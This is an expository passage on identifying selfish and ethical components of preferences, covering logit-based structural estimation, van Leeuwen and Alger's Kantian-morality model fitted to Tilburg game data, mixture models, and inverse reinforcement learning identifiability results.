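Fast deciders gave less when contributing was expensive and more when it was cheap, though the difference in the middle row could be due to chance. A simple explanation is that people decide quickly when one option is clearly better for them, all things considered. Decision times would then be evidence of how strongly someone prefers an option under W, not of whether S or E came into play first. This explanation is simpler than supposing that speed reveals people's first instinct, because that instinct would have to turn from selfish to generous as the payment rose.

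*The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics* reviews the wider evidence and advises against firm conclusions about social preferences and decision times.

Forcing people to hurry lets the experimenter control the time, but a resulting rise in gifts could be mistaken for evidence of an ethical instinct. In Hutcherson and colleagues' model, a person in a hurry may lower the thresholds, and a mostly selfish person with lower thresholds gives more by accident. Krajbich and colleagues say that their own results don't settle what time pressure does.

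## Estimating the components and the weight

Measuring S and E in separate tasks requires a new set of choices for each component. An analyst can instead write down one model that contains every component and a rule for mistakes, then look for the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. Economists call this *structural estimation*. DellaVigna and colleagues used it to estimate the cost of refusing a solicitor at $3.75. A weakness of the method is that the software usually returns a number for every parameter, even if the choices contain no information about it.

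### From choices to a likelihood

Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between $1 for themselves and a larger sum for a stranger. The analyst first picks a functional form, such as W = x + by, where b is the value of a stranger's dollar. The analyst then assumes that a random error shifts the value of each option on each occasion. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the chance that the person gives has a simple form, the *logit* formula:

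P(give) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(by − 1)/σ))

Here y is the amount the stranger would receive, and σ is the size of the errors in dollars. When the two options are equally good, the person gives half the time. When σ is small, even a slight advantage determines the choice.

Say the person faces each of two menus 100 times. They give 40 times when the stranger would get $2, and 77 times when the stranger would get $4. The *likelihood* is the probability that the model assigns to this whole record. Its logarithm is easier to handle:

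40 ln P₂ + 60 ln(1 − P₂) + 77 ln P₄ + 23 ln(1 − P₄)

where P₂ and P₄ are the chances of giving on the two menus. The expression is highest, at −121.2, when b = 0.4 and σ = 0.5. A model of a selfish person, with b = 0, can do no better than −138.6, and it gets there only by treating every choice as a coin flip. (Two menus are just enough to find two parameters. Testing the formula takes more.)

Now suppose the analyst believes that the person is a divided self, with S = x, E = x + ky and a weight λ on S. Let c be the size of the utility units. Then

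W = c[λx + (1 − λ)(x + ky)] = c[x + (1 − λ)k·y]

and the number that enters the logit formula is

(c/σ)·[(1 − λ)k·y − 1]

The model has four parameters, but they affect the choices only through c/σ and (1 − λ)k. The record shows that c/σ is 2 and (1 − λ)k is 0.4. All the rows below share these two values, so they all have a log-likelihood of −121.2.

| Size of utility c | Error σ | Weight λ | Stranger's weight in E, k |
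|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.9 | 4 |

The freedom in c and σ is harmless. Doubling every utility and every error changes no choice, so the analyst can set c = 1 and measure utility in dollars. Some analysts set σ = 1 instead. The weights on x and y are then 2 and 0.8 for this person, but 1 and 0.4 for someone with the same tastes who makes errors twice as large. An analyst who compared the weights on y would wrongly conclude that the second person cares half as much about strangers, but the ratio of the y weight to the x weight is 0.4 for both people.

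λ and k can vary freely because a fixed weighted sum collapses into one utility, and no convention about units removes this freedom. To estimate λ, the analyst needs a model in which E depends on something that S does not, and data in which that thing varies.

### Asking what would happen if the other person did the same

Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, built such a model. Their ethical term comes from Kant's test of whether a person could want everyone to act as they do. In a game for two people, it is the money a player would earn if the other player used the same strategy. The full utility function is

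U = (1 − κ)x − α·max(y − x, 0) − β·max(x − y, 0) + κx*

where x* is that hypothetical payoff and κ is the weight on it. The terms with α and β are the Fehr–Schmidt penalties for being behind and being ahead. The first three terms are averages over the ways the game could go, given what the player expects the other person to do, while x* is an average over the ways it could go if both people used the player's own strategy. If α and β are zero, U is the familiar weighted sum with S = x, E = x* and λ = 1 − κ. Both parts are amounts of money, which supplies the common scale.

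A dictator game cannot reveal κ, because a Kantian and an altruist can make the same choices in it. Suppose two people are equally likely to be the dictator, and gifts triple in value. An altruist with W = x + 0.4y gives, because each dollar given adds 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 to W and subtracts only 1. A Kantian with κ = 0.4 also gives. Giving a dollar costs her $1 as dictator, but she would gain $3 as recipient if the other person did the same, and she weights that gain by 0.4. The altruist and the Kantian make the same gifts whatever the multiplier. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2021), in an earlier version of the study, prove this equivalence and use it to explain why they chose games in which both players act.

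One of these is a trust game. The first player can refuse to invest, which leaves both players with 30 points. If the first player invests, the second either gives back, so that both get R points, or keeps the money, so that the first gets 10 and the second gets 90. Someone who would give back as second player may still expect the other person to keep the money. If they care only about who ends up with what, R doesn't affect whether they invest as first player, because they don't expect to receive it.

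A Kantian does take R into account. If both players invested and gave back, each would earn R in either role, compared with 30 if neither invested. Suppose κ is 0.25 and the person doesn't mind being behind. This person loses 20 points by investing when they move first, which averages 10 over the two roles, for a weighted loss of 0.75 × 10 = 7.5. If R is 50, the hypothetical gain is 20 points, weighted to 0.25 × 20 = 5, which is less than 7.5, so they refuse. If R is 70, the weighted gain is 10, so they invest. The analyst can explain this change only by knowing what the same person would do as second player, so everyone has to choose in both roles.

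The analyst also has to know what people expect. With R at 50, a completely selfish person invests if they think more than half of second players give back. In the experiment, 18 per cent did. An analyst who assumed everybody knew this figure would wrongly attribute a selfish optimist's investment to morality. The Kantian term doesn't depend on expectations, so a person with a high κ should respond less to their own beliefs.

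### What the choices in 18 games implied

In the experiment, 136 people at Tilburg University each played six trust games, six prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved first, and six small ultimatum games. In the ultimatum games, the first player could propose an equal or unequal split, and the second could reject the unequal one. Participants said what they would do at every point in both roles, then guessed what percentage of the others would make each choice. The experimenters paid them for their decisions in one randomly chosen game and for the accuracy of a guess in another.

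Van Leeuwen and Alger first fitted the model to each person separately. The main results exclude 24 people who had at least one parameter estimate above 2 or below −2. Among the other 112, the median estimates were 0.11 for α, 0.18 for β and 0.10 for κ. In this model, the typical person therefore puts about a tenth as much weight on the Kantian question as on everything to do with their own money.

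Despite that average, the evidence for any one person is weak. The researchers also tested which version of the model best described each participant, penalizing each extra parameter. The best version included κ for 21 of the 112 participants and β for 77, and it was plain self-interest for another 21. Eighteen games may be too few to detect a small κ in one person.

Predicting choices is a stricter test. Van Leeuwen and Alger estimated the parameters from 17 of the 18 games, predicted the choices in the remaining game, and repeated this with each game left out in turn. Random guessing would get 21 per cent right. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions with separate parameters for each person and with one set for everybody.

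| Model | Separate parameters | One set for everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest only | 48.8 | 48.8 |
| Inequity terms (α, β) | 55.2 | 44.0 |
| Inequity terms and κ | 55.5 | 47.9 |
| Inequity terms and reciprocity | 59.1 | 45.1 |
| All of these | 58.8 | 48.1 |

Reciprocity here means that α and β depend on how kind the other player's first move was. Adding it improves the individual predictions by about four points, while adding κ improves them by 0.3. So the Kantian term helps describe choices the analyst has already seen but adds little to predictions of new ones. In the second column, a model that gives every participant the same concern for others predicts worse than one that assumes they are all selfish.

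The estimates also depend on two choices about the model. The first is how to value money. The figures so far treat each point as worth the same. If utility is logarithmic instead, so that each further point is worth less, the κ estimated for the group as a whole doubles from 0.10 to 0.20, and its β falls from 0.24 to about zero. In the ultimatum games, a person might propose an equal split because they dislike being ahead or because they dislike the risk of a rejection. An analyst who values every point equally rules out the second reason and attributes the proposal entirely to the first. The logarithmic version fits better. It also contains a large group with a negative β, meaning that they like being ahead. The 2021 version of the study, which allowed for risk aversion in its main estimates, described this group as spiteful.

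The second choice is whether to use people's stated beliefs about what others will do or what the others actually did. When van Leeuwen and Alger replaced the stated guesses with actual behavior, κ for the group almost tripled to 0.27, α rose from 0.16 to 0.41, and the fit became much worse. The two sets of individual κ estimates were only loosely related, with a rank correlation of 0.22. An experimenter who had not asked for the guesses would therefore have judged the group much more moral and ranked its members quite differently.

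### Types of people and selves within a person

Carpenter and Robbett used a finite mixture model, which estimates the parameters of a few types and each type's share of the population. This is a middle option between estimating one set of parameters for everybody and a separate set for each person. The computer starts with a guess about the types and calculates the probability that each person belongs to each one. It then uses those probabilities to re-estimate the types, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

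Adrian Bruhin, Ernst Fehr and Daniel Schunk used this method in a 2019 study of social preferences. By van Leeuwen and Alger's account, they found that a small number of types described their participants well. One was strongly altruistic and another disliked being behind, but none was purely selfish. Their model had no Kantian term. Van Leeuwen and Alger applied the same method to a model that did, with these results (σ is in points, each worth 17 euro cents):

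| | Share | α (behind) | β (ahead) | κ | σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One type** | 100% | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 7.2 |
| **Two types** | 62% | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 8.4 |
| | 38% | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 4.0 |
| **Three types** | 48% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 8.8 |
| | 17% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 6.5 |
| | 36% | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 3.7 |

The types differ in how they feel about being ahead, but hardly at all in κ. In the published article, van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) also conclude that every type has a Kantian concern, whether the model has two types or three. One standard criterion for choosing the number of types favours two, and another favours three. With three types, the model correctly predicts 55.8 per cent of choices in a game not used to estimate it, slightly more than the same model with separate parameters for each person.

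As with random switching earlier, population totals do not distinguish such types from people who each switch between S and E, but repeated choices do. Suppose half of a population is selfish and keeps the money 90 per cent of the time, while the other half is ethical and keeps it 20 per cent of the time. In a second population, everybody has both selves and follows each half the time. People keep the money in 55 per cent of choices in both populations, but the patterns of choices differ if each person chooses twice.

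| | Keeps both times | Keeps once | Gives both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two types of people | 42.5% | 25.0% | 32.5% |
| Everybody switches | 30.3% | 49.5% | 20.2% |

The likelihoods show where the difference comes from. Let φ be the share of selfish people, or the share of occasions on which the selfish self decides, and let P₁ and P₂ be the chances that the selfish and ethical rankings give to a particular choice. For types, the probability of one person's record is

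φ·[P₁(first) × P₁(second) × …] + (1 − φ)·[P₂(first) × P₂(second) × …]

and for switching selves it is

[φP₁(first) + (1 − φ)P₂(first)] × [φP₁(second) + (1 − φ)P₂(second)] × …

A person's type is drawn once and applies to every choice, whereas a person who switches draws again for each choice. With one choice per person, the formulas for the two cases are identical.

Most of van Leeuwen and Alger's participants fell into one type with a probability close to 1. This shows that one type fits each of these people much better than the other, but it doesn't show that either fits well, so it doesn't prove that the types are real. Suppose everyone in the second population above chose 18 times and was sorted into the two types of the first population, who keep the money 90 and 20 per cent of the time. A person who happened to keep the money 12 times would be classed as selfish with a probability above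 99 per cent, and one who kept it nine times would be classed as ethical with a probability above 99 per cent. Only those who kept it 10 or 11 times would remain in doubt, so about two thirds of people would receive a confident label, although they are all alike. With enough people, estimating the types from these choices, as van Leeuwen and Alger did with theirs, would reveal the mistake, because the best fit would be close to a single type that keeps the money 55 per cent of the time.

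The number of times each person keeps the money is better evidence than a confident label. The counts would cluster around 16 and 4 if the types were real, but around 10 if people switched between selves. An analyst can also fit both models and compare their likelihoods. Neither approach helps if the same self makes the choices for hours, because everyone then looks like a pure type throughout a session. To detect such slow switching, an analyst needs choices by the same person on different days.

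### Rejected offers

If κ and the inequity terms describe people and not just their choices in these 18 games, they should also predict behaviour in other games. *Social preferences or moral concerns* (Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2025) used them to study a standard ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum and both get nothing if the other rejects the proposal. Economists have long disagreed about whether people reject low offers to defend fairness or out of spite toward the proposer.

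Under van Leeuwen and Alger's utility function, someone offered y dollars out of $10 accepts if the money is worth more to them than the gap is painful:

(1 − κ)y > α(10 − 2y)

If each dollar has the same value to someone and they would accept their own offers, they reject anything below 10α/(1 − κ + 2α), where α measures their spite and κ their morality. If α is zero, they accept every positive offer unless κ is exactly 1. If α is 0.2, they reject offers below $1.43 when κ is 0 and below $2.22 when κ is 0.5. Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe conclude that spite causes rejections and morality strengthens its effect.

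Both halves of that conclusion depend on how the model describes people. "Spite" is their word for a positive α, which means only that a person will pay to avoid being behind. The person may enjoy hurting the proposer, which belongs to S, or judge the offer unfair, which belongs to E. The amplification depends on how utility is scaled. The rejection point depends on α and κ only through the ratio α/(1 − κ), so an analyst who scaled utility so that the person's own money always had a weight of 1 would estimate that ratio directly and find that morality had no effect on rejections. In the original scaling, a higher κ matters because it lowers the weight on money while α stays the same.

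They then refitted the three-type model to 96 of the Tilburg participants, using a logarithmic value of money, and predicted what each type would do in two games the participants had not played.

| Share | α | β | κ | Predicted gift as dictator | Rejects offers below |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 38% | 1% |
| 33% | −0.02 | −0.08 | 0.22 | 10% | accepts all |
| 38% | 0.28 | −0.30 | 0.19 | 0% | 3% |

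The pattern matches a 2014 experiment by Pablo Brañas-Garza and colleagues, in which the people most likely to reject low offers were those who gave either nothing or half as dictators. But the predicted rejection points are much lower than those in the experiment. The generous type would turn down only offers below about 14 cents out of €10, and the average across individuals is 3 per cent of the sum, compared with 33 per cent in the 2014 experiment. An analyst who used these predictions to forecast behaviour in the new game would have been badly wrong, though Juan-Bartroli and Rivero-Wildemauwe present the comparison as qualitative and point out that 81 per cent of the Tilburg participants would accept even a split of 85 to 15.

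Some games cannot separate morality from concern for others. In *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism*, Savva, Lombardi and Jain (2026) discuss a rule under which each player's opponents do whatever is best for that player, which produces a *Berge equilibrium*. In a prisoner's dilemma, this rule leads both players to cooperate, and so does a Kantian rule under which each player asks what would happen if everyone changed course together. Savva and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Burak Ünveren and others that, in symmetric games, efficient Berge equilibria are almost always outcomes of the Kantian rule too. They conclude that the two rules are observationally equivalent in social dilemmas. An experimenter could not tell which rule the players followed, even from thousands of rounds of mutual cooperation.

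### Difficult sums and apparent generosity

The logit formula treats a mistake as a random push that is equally likely to favour either option. Witzig (2024), in *Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences*, tested whether difficulty can push people towards one option. 300 participants repeatedly chose between a payment for themselves and a payment for somebody else. Some saw the two amounts, while others had to work out each amount by adding up a sum. Those who did the arithmetic responded less to changes in the payments, as the logit formula with a larger σ would predict, but they also chose the other person's payment significantly more often.

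Witzig's explanation is that people who perceive numbers imprecisely rely partly on what they expect the numbers to be. Suppose someone values another person's euro at 25 cents, so they should take the money for themselves whenever their own payment is more than 25 per cent of the other person's. They expect it to be about 20 per cent, and when the amounts are hard to read, they perceive the geometric mean of the true and expected ratios. If the true ratio is 30 per cent, they perceive √(0.30 × 0.20), or 24.5 per cent, and give up the money. They take it only when the true ratio passes 31 per cent. An analyst would report that they value the other person's euro at 31 cents. Increasing σ would not correct this, because σ changes how steeply choices respond to the payments but not the point at which the person is indifferent.

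To check that the effect came from the numbers and not from participants' feelings about others, Witzig gave them the same numbers again and asked which of two quantities was larger. The arithmetic affected their answers in a similar way, even though nobody else's money was involved. He concludes that estimates of social preferences are likely to be biased, and that studies that sort people into types may have the same bias. He also reports that his model of noisy perception fits the choices better than a standard random utility model. The direction of the bias can vary with people's expectations, however, and someone who expected their own payment to be relatively large would look more selfish as the sums got harder.

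This matters for any experiment that compares an easy task with a difficult one. If private choices are simple and public ones involve more information, the estimated weight could change because people read the payoffs differently, even if λ is unchanged.

### Fitting the model to a language model

Lu, Chen and Hansen (2025) fitted van Leeuwen and Alger's utility function to the choices of a language model. A language model is in some ways a convenient subject, because an experimenter can ask it the same question a thousand times in separate conversations without it remembering its earlier answers. This removes one obstacle to telling switching from a fixed weight. The logit formula also suits a language model, which uses the same formula to turn scores into probabilities when it picks each word. A setting called *temperature* divides the scores, so if the answer is a single word, doubling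 the temperature doubles the estimated σ and leaves α, β and κ unchanged. At a temperature of zero, the model always gives its top-scoring answer. The likelihood then keeps improving as σ shrinks, and the choices can only narrow the other parameters to ranges.

A fitted κ of 0.1 for a language model summarises how its answers change with the payoffs in the prompts. This helps predict its answers in similar games, but it is weaker evidence about motives than the same number for a student in Tilburg, who kept the money. A language model doesn't receive the points the prompt assigns to it, so a large weight on them may reflect how people in its training text play such games, or how it interprets the instructions. An experimenter could reword the prompt without changing the payoffs and estimate κ again. If κ moved from 0.1 to 0.3, it would reflect the wording as much as the language model. Even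 if κ stayed the same, the split into S and E would still depend on the formula the experimenter chose, as it does for people.

### Checking an estimate

Before collecting any data, an analyst can invent people with known parameters, simulate their choices, and check whether the method recovers those parameters. Van Leeuwen and Alger did this while choosing their games, simulating 500 people with values of κ between 0 and 0.5. The estimates were almost exact with errors of half a point, and most were still near the truth with errors of five points, close to the median of 4.5 that they later found in real participants. With errors of 20 points, many estimates were far from the truth. The simulated people had randomly drawn beliefs, unrelated to their preferences. Real people who would give back may also expect others to do so, which makes beliefs and preferences harder to separate.

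This kind of recovery test assumes that the model is true. A second test is worth running on simulated people who follow a different rule, such as Witzig's noisy perception or random switching between selves, to see what κ the method estimates when their rule has no κ.

The next check looks for directions in which the likelihood is flat. The analyst fixes one parameter at several values in turn and re-estimates the others. In the first example, fixing λ at 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 gives the same log-likelihood, −121.2, because k changes to compensate, so λ cannot be estimated from these data. Van Leeuwen and Alger's κ passes this check for the group as a whole, because fixing it at zero lowers the log-likelihood from −2,441 to −2,477.

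The likelihood does seem to have been nearly flat for some individuals. One participant's κ was estimated at 39,590, although the theory allows nothing above 1. This can happen when enormous values of κ and σ together fit someone's choices best. At that size, doubling κ, σ, α and β together hardly changes the probability of any choice. Van Leeuwen and Alger suggest that the participants with extreme estimates either followed some other rule or chose too erratically for any utility function to describe. For the largest models, they started the search from thousands of different values, which guards against stopping at the wrong peak but doesn't help when the likelihood has no peak.

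The analyst should also fit the best available model with a single utility function and compare its predictions with those of the two-utility model on games that were not used to fit either. A model of plain self-interest is too easy to beat to serve as the comparison. In the Tilburg data, a model with reciprocity and no ethical term predicted individual choices better than the model with κ.

Finally, an analyst can report every decomposition that fits equally well, along with the assumption behind each. Take the group estimates from Tilburg, with α = 0.16, β = 0.24 and κ = 0.10. If the dislike of inequality is part of self-interest, then

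S = x − 0.18·max(y − x, 0) − 0.27·max(x − y, 0) and E = x*

If it is an ethical judgement, then

S = x and E = x* − 1.6·max(y − x, 0) − 2.4·max(x − y, 0)

In both cases λ is 0.9, and the two versions assign the same probability to every choice in all 18 games. But suppose this person can divide $10 with a stranger, and was equally likely to have been the recipient. Under the first E, every division is equally good, because they would get back as recipient whatever they gave as dictator. Under the second, they should give $5.

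## Recovering several reward functions from demonstrations

The games in Tilburg ended after a move or two. A machine that watches someone for months records choices that change what the person can do later. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from such behaviour. An observer can recover a person's total reward by watching them in suitably different circumstances. Splitting that total into a self-interested part and an ethical part takes further assumptions, even if the observer has seen the person give the two parts different weights.

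### Rewards that arrive over time

IRL usually describes a person's situation as a Markov decision process. At each step the person is in some *state*, such as at home or at a shelter, and takes an *action*. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, and a *reward* function R assigns a number to each action in each state. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. If rₜ is the reward at step t, the person follows the *policy* (a rule for acting in every state) with the highest expected value of

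r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from recorded behaviour. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) warns that demonstrations alone do not identify the reward function, because several reward functions can make the same policy optimal.

In the multi-objective version, each action has several rewards, and R is their weighted sum. With two rewards, R has the familiar form λS + (1 − λ)E, but S and E now apply to intermediate actions as well as final outcomes.

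Suppose a woman can stay at home or walk to a shelter, where she either serves food or washes up. Her discount factor is 0.9, and staying at home is worth 0. Two accounts of her fit:

| | Walk | Serve food | Wash up | Value of setting out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She goes to help | −2 | 5 | 3 | −2 + 0.9 × 5 = 2.5 |
| She likes the walk | 2.5 | 0 | −2 | 2.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 2.5 |

On both accounts, she walks to the shelter and serves food. Random errors of the same size don't help the observer tell the accounts apart, because the gaps between her options are the same in both rows. But the first account describes someone who puts up with a walk to help the people at the shelter, while the second describes someone who gets nothing from helping them.

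### Recovering the total reward

In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) prove that this problem is general. They study people whose choices contain random errors of a known size, much as in the logit formula. For any such policy, an observer can choose any number as the value of being in each state, and exactly one reward function will fit both those values and the policy.

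The policy does not determine the rewards because there are more unknowns than equations. With ten states and three actions, there are 30 rewards to find. The policy gives only two independent probabilities per state, since the three must sum to one. That makes 20 equations and leaves ten rewards free, one for each state.

A second set of observations can supply the missing equations. In the example, suppose the shelter opens four days in ten, and the woman learns whether it is open when she arrives. If her motive is to help, setting out is worth −2 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 5 = −0.2, so she stays at home, but if she likes the walk, she still goes. A different discount factor would also distinguish the two motives. At γ = 0.3, she would stay at home if her motive were to help, but would still go if she liked the walk.

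Cao and colleagues prove that a person's behaviour under two known discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, identifies the reward up to an added constant. The constant does not matter, because a bonus the person gets whatever they do does not affect their choices. The theorem also allows that no reward function fits both sets of behaviour, in which case either the reward changed or the model of the person is wrong.

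Observers rarely know people's discount factors. Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, discuss intensive care teams that differ in how quickly they take patients off ventilators, though the teams may share a goal and differ only in patience. If the observer assumes the wrong discount factors, there may be no reward function that fits the teams' choices, or there may be exactly one, which can be wrong. Yao and colleagues found that with more than two experts, only a small set of discount factors fitted at all, so data from more people provide some protection against this error. These results assume that each person discounts the whole reward at one rate, which is not true of someone whose selfish temptations fade faster with delay than their ethics, as in Noor and Ren's model.

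Instead of waiting for circumstances to change, an experimenter may be able to choose them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities at will and watch an agent that makes no errors. Each state has one reward. The procedure has two stages:

- The experimenter pairs off the states and lets the agent stay in one or move to the other. The preferred states go through to another round, as in a knockout tournament, until the best is left. A similar tournament finds the worst.
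- In every other state, the agent can stay or take a gamble between the best state and the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, which places each state on a scale from 0 to 1.

Each experiment tests many states at once. For 64 states, six rounds find the best, six more find the worst, and another six place every remaining state to within 1 per cent of the scale. The number of experiments grows logarithmically with the number of states and the precision required. The reward is known up to a positive rescaling and an added constant, because an agent that makes no errors gives no natural unit.

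Amin and Singh call two kinds of ambiguity *representational*, because no experiment can remove them. One is that rescaling the reward and adding a constant makes no difference to behaviour. The other is that the agent may value every state equally. Such an agent may do anything, so it can behave exactly like one with real preferences. Amin and Singh call any other ambiguity *experimental*, and the right choice of environments can remove it.

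Real experimenters have less control. Amin and Singh simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a maze of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1, and the others had none. With a single maze, the best method they tried was still off by more than 5 on the reward of at least one square.

In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turn the theorem about two environments into a test that can be computed before collecting demonstrations. They combine the transition probabilities and discount factors of both environments in one matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix is one less than twice the number of states. On a grid of 100 squares, two experts were enough to identify the reward this way when their moves went astray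 at different rates or when they had different discount factors.

The test also shows that no number of experts is enough to identify the reward if the state includes a variable that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather. Suppose the woman grieves over a famine abroad that she can't affect, and each day of it lowers her reward by 3 whatever she does. She would make the same choices without the grief, so her behaviour, like the purchases discussed earlier, doesn't reveal a concern she can't act on.

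### Why two contexts do not give two components

None of these theorems divides R into S and E. They all assume that everyone the observer watches has the same reward function while the environment or discount factor varies. Even a perfectly recovered R is a single function, and the earlier equivalence for a fixed weight applies to it.

To learn how the total reward splits into S and E, the observer instead needs the weight λ to change while S and E stay the same. Each context then has its own total reward, and recovering each total takes two environments. For example, the observer might watch the woman alone, both when the shelter always opens and when it opens at random, and then watch her under the same two conditions with a friend. If the friend appeared just as the opening hours changed, an observer applying a theorem that assumes one fixed reward could mistake a change in λ for a fact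 about how much she likes walking.

Say the observer has done all this properly and knows her total reward in both contexts, measured from staying at home as zero:

R₁ = 0.8S + 0.2E when she is alone

R₂ = 0.3S + 0.7E when she is with a friend

If the observer also knows the weights, the rest is school algebra:

S = 1.4R₁ − 0.4R₂ and E = 1.6R₂ − 0.6R₁

Suppose she can spend a day on a paid shift, driving patients to a clinic for lower pay, or at the shelter. When she is alone, her reward R₁ is 8 for the shift, 7.2 for driving and 2 for the shelter, so she takes the shift. When she is with a friend, her reward R₂ is 3 for the shift, 7.7 for driving and 7 for the shelter, so she drives patients. The table gives the true S and E, followed by two other pairs that fit both contexts exactly.

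| Weight on S alone, with friend | S for shift, driving, shelter | E for shift, driving, shelter | Best day by E |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.3 (true) | 10, 7, 0 | 0, 8, 10 | shelter |
| 1, 0 | 8, 7.2, 2 | 3, 7.7, 7 | driving |
| 0.7, 0.4 | 13, 6.7, −3 | −3.7, 8.4, 13.7 | shelter |

The middle row is for an observer who assumes that she is purely selfish when alone and purely ethical in company. Her behavior in both contexts is consistent with this assumption, but it leads the observer to the wrong conclusion about what she thinks is right.

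The possible answers follow a pattern. A weighted average lies between the things it averages, so S and E have to lie at R₁ and R₂ or further out in the same directions:

S = R₁ + t(R₁ − R₂) and E = R₂ + u(R₂ − R₁)

where t and u can be any numbers from zero upwards. Here t is 0.4 and u is 0.6. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights on S in the two contexts, u = λ₂/(λ₁ − λ₂). The observer does learn something about the components, because R₂ − R₁ is half of E − S. The choices therefore show which days look better ethically than selfishly, and by how much relative to one another, but not how far out either component lies.

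This much requires weights that are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. Without that restriction, the observer can take any two blends of R₁ and R₂ that are not multiples of each other, call them S and E, and find weights that reproduce her behaviour in both contexts.

A third context tests the model but doesn't remove the ambiguity. If she weights S and E equally when she is with a stranger, her total reward there must be 0.4R₁ + 0.6R₂. If no blend of R₁ and R₂ fits, something other than λ has changed. A context more extreme than the first two also narrows the range of possible S and E. If she put only 5 per cent of the weight on S in some context, her reward there would be close to E, although the observer couldn't tell how close.

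Even with known weights, small errors in R₁ and R₂ can make the estimate of E inaccurate. If R₁ and R₂ each have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the error in E has a standard deviation of about 1.7. If the weights on S had been 0.55 and 0.45, the formula would be E = 5.5R₂ − 4.5R₁, and that standard deviation would be about 7.1. An experiment that barely changes the weight therefore gives imprecise estimates of the components, even if the experimenter knows the exact size of the change.

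The algebra also needs R₁ and R₂ on one scale. An observer who used Amin and Singh's method would set each to run from 0 to 1 and, with the correct weights, would find that driving patients is 86 per cent of the way from the shift to the shelter on E, when the true figure is 80. A known error size puts both functions on the same scale, provided that the woman is equally careful in both contexts.

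### What would settle the split

More demonstrations of the same kind leave t and u undetermined, so the observer has to add something else. The table shows what several additions would achieve in this example.

| Added information | What it fixes | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Her weights are 0.8 and 0.3 | S and E | Someone measured the weights in the same units as S and E |
| S is proportional to her pay | S only | She gets nothing for herself from helping |
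| Another person acts on E alone | E only | That person has the same ethics, on a known scale |
| The shelter is worth 0 on S, and the shift is worth 0 on E | S and E | She doesn't enjoy the shelter, and her wages support nobody else |
| No day is worse than staying at home on either component | t is at most 0.4 and u at most 0.6 | Neither component counts any of these days as a loss |

Each component needs its own restriction. Knowing that S is her pay gives t = 0.4, because the shelter is worth nothing to her only at that value. It does not determine u. The choices of a purely ethical demonstrator would, if one exists. A judge or a charity trustee may come close while at work, when their own money is not at stake, though they may still care about their reputation.

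The fourth row is an example of *sparsity*, the assumption that each component is zero for many of the things a person can do. This assumption is powerful because a single known zero fixes how far out a component lies, but it is easy to get wrong. If she enjoys the company at the shelter, S is really 1 there, and the observer will set t too high and overstate how much she values her pay.

The restriction on signs in the last row assumes less, but it doesn't determine which day is her best by E. It allows u to be anything from 0 to 0.6, and driving patients is best if u is below about 0.16, while the shelter is best if u is above it.

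Labelling the contexts helps even less. If the observer knows only that ethics counts for more when she is with a friend, that rules out swapping the names of S and E but leaves t and u as free as before. A label such as "purely ethical" would set u to zero, but that label is false in this example.

Knowing the features can help recover R itself as well as the split. Rolland and colleagues show this with a simulated firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates independently of its decisions. Because of these fluctuations, observing two experts is not enough to identify the reward. But if the observer knows that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, and can calculate all three, the observer can recover the weights exactly. This requires ruling out in advance every reward function that depends on anything else.

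### What existing methods recover

Some methods sort demonstrations by intention. According to Yao and colleagues, a 2011 method by Monica Babes and others groups demonstrations by task and then fits a reward function to each group. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) extends the idea to an unknown number of intentions. It reports better results than earlier methods on two benchmark tasks, and presents evidence that assuming too many or too few intentions hurts performance.

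Whether the groups correspond to S and E depends on the mixing rule. If a person follows S on some days and E on others, sorting the demonstrations can recover both. The woman in the example always mixes the two, so the same method would return R₁ and R₂ rather than S and E. The middle row of the table of weights above shows the situation of an analyst who mistook R₁ and R₂ for her selfish and ethical utilities.

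Other methods start with a list of objectives and learn only the weights. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as dollars earned and meals served. The method looks for weights whose best policy produces the same expected discounted total of each feature as the demonstrator's. Many sets of weights can match the demonstrator's behaviour in this way, including all-zero weights, which make any policy optimal.

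If a method of this kind estimates that a meal served is worth four dollars to someone, it has estimated part of the person's total reward, W in the earlier notation, not their ethics. An analyst who assigns meals to E and dollars to S chooses that split before looking at any data.

Two papers from 2026 learn the components too, by asking people about them. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), people compare two courses of action by one value at a time. The method learns a reward function for each value from these comparisons, then uses IRL to estimate from demonstrations how much weight each agent puts on each value.

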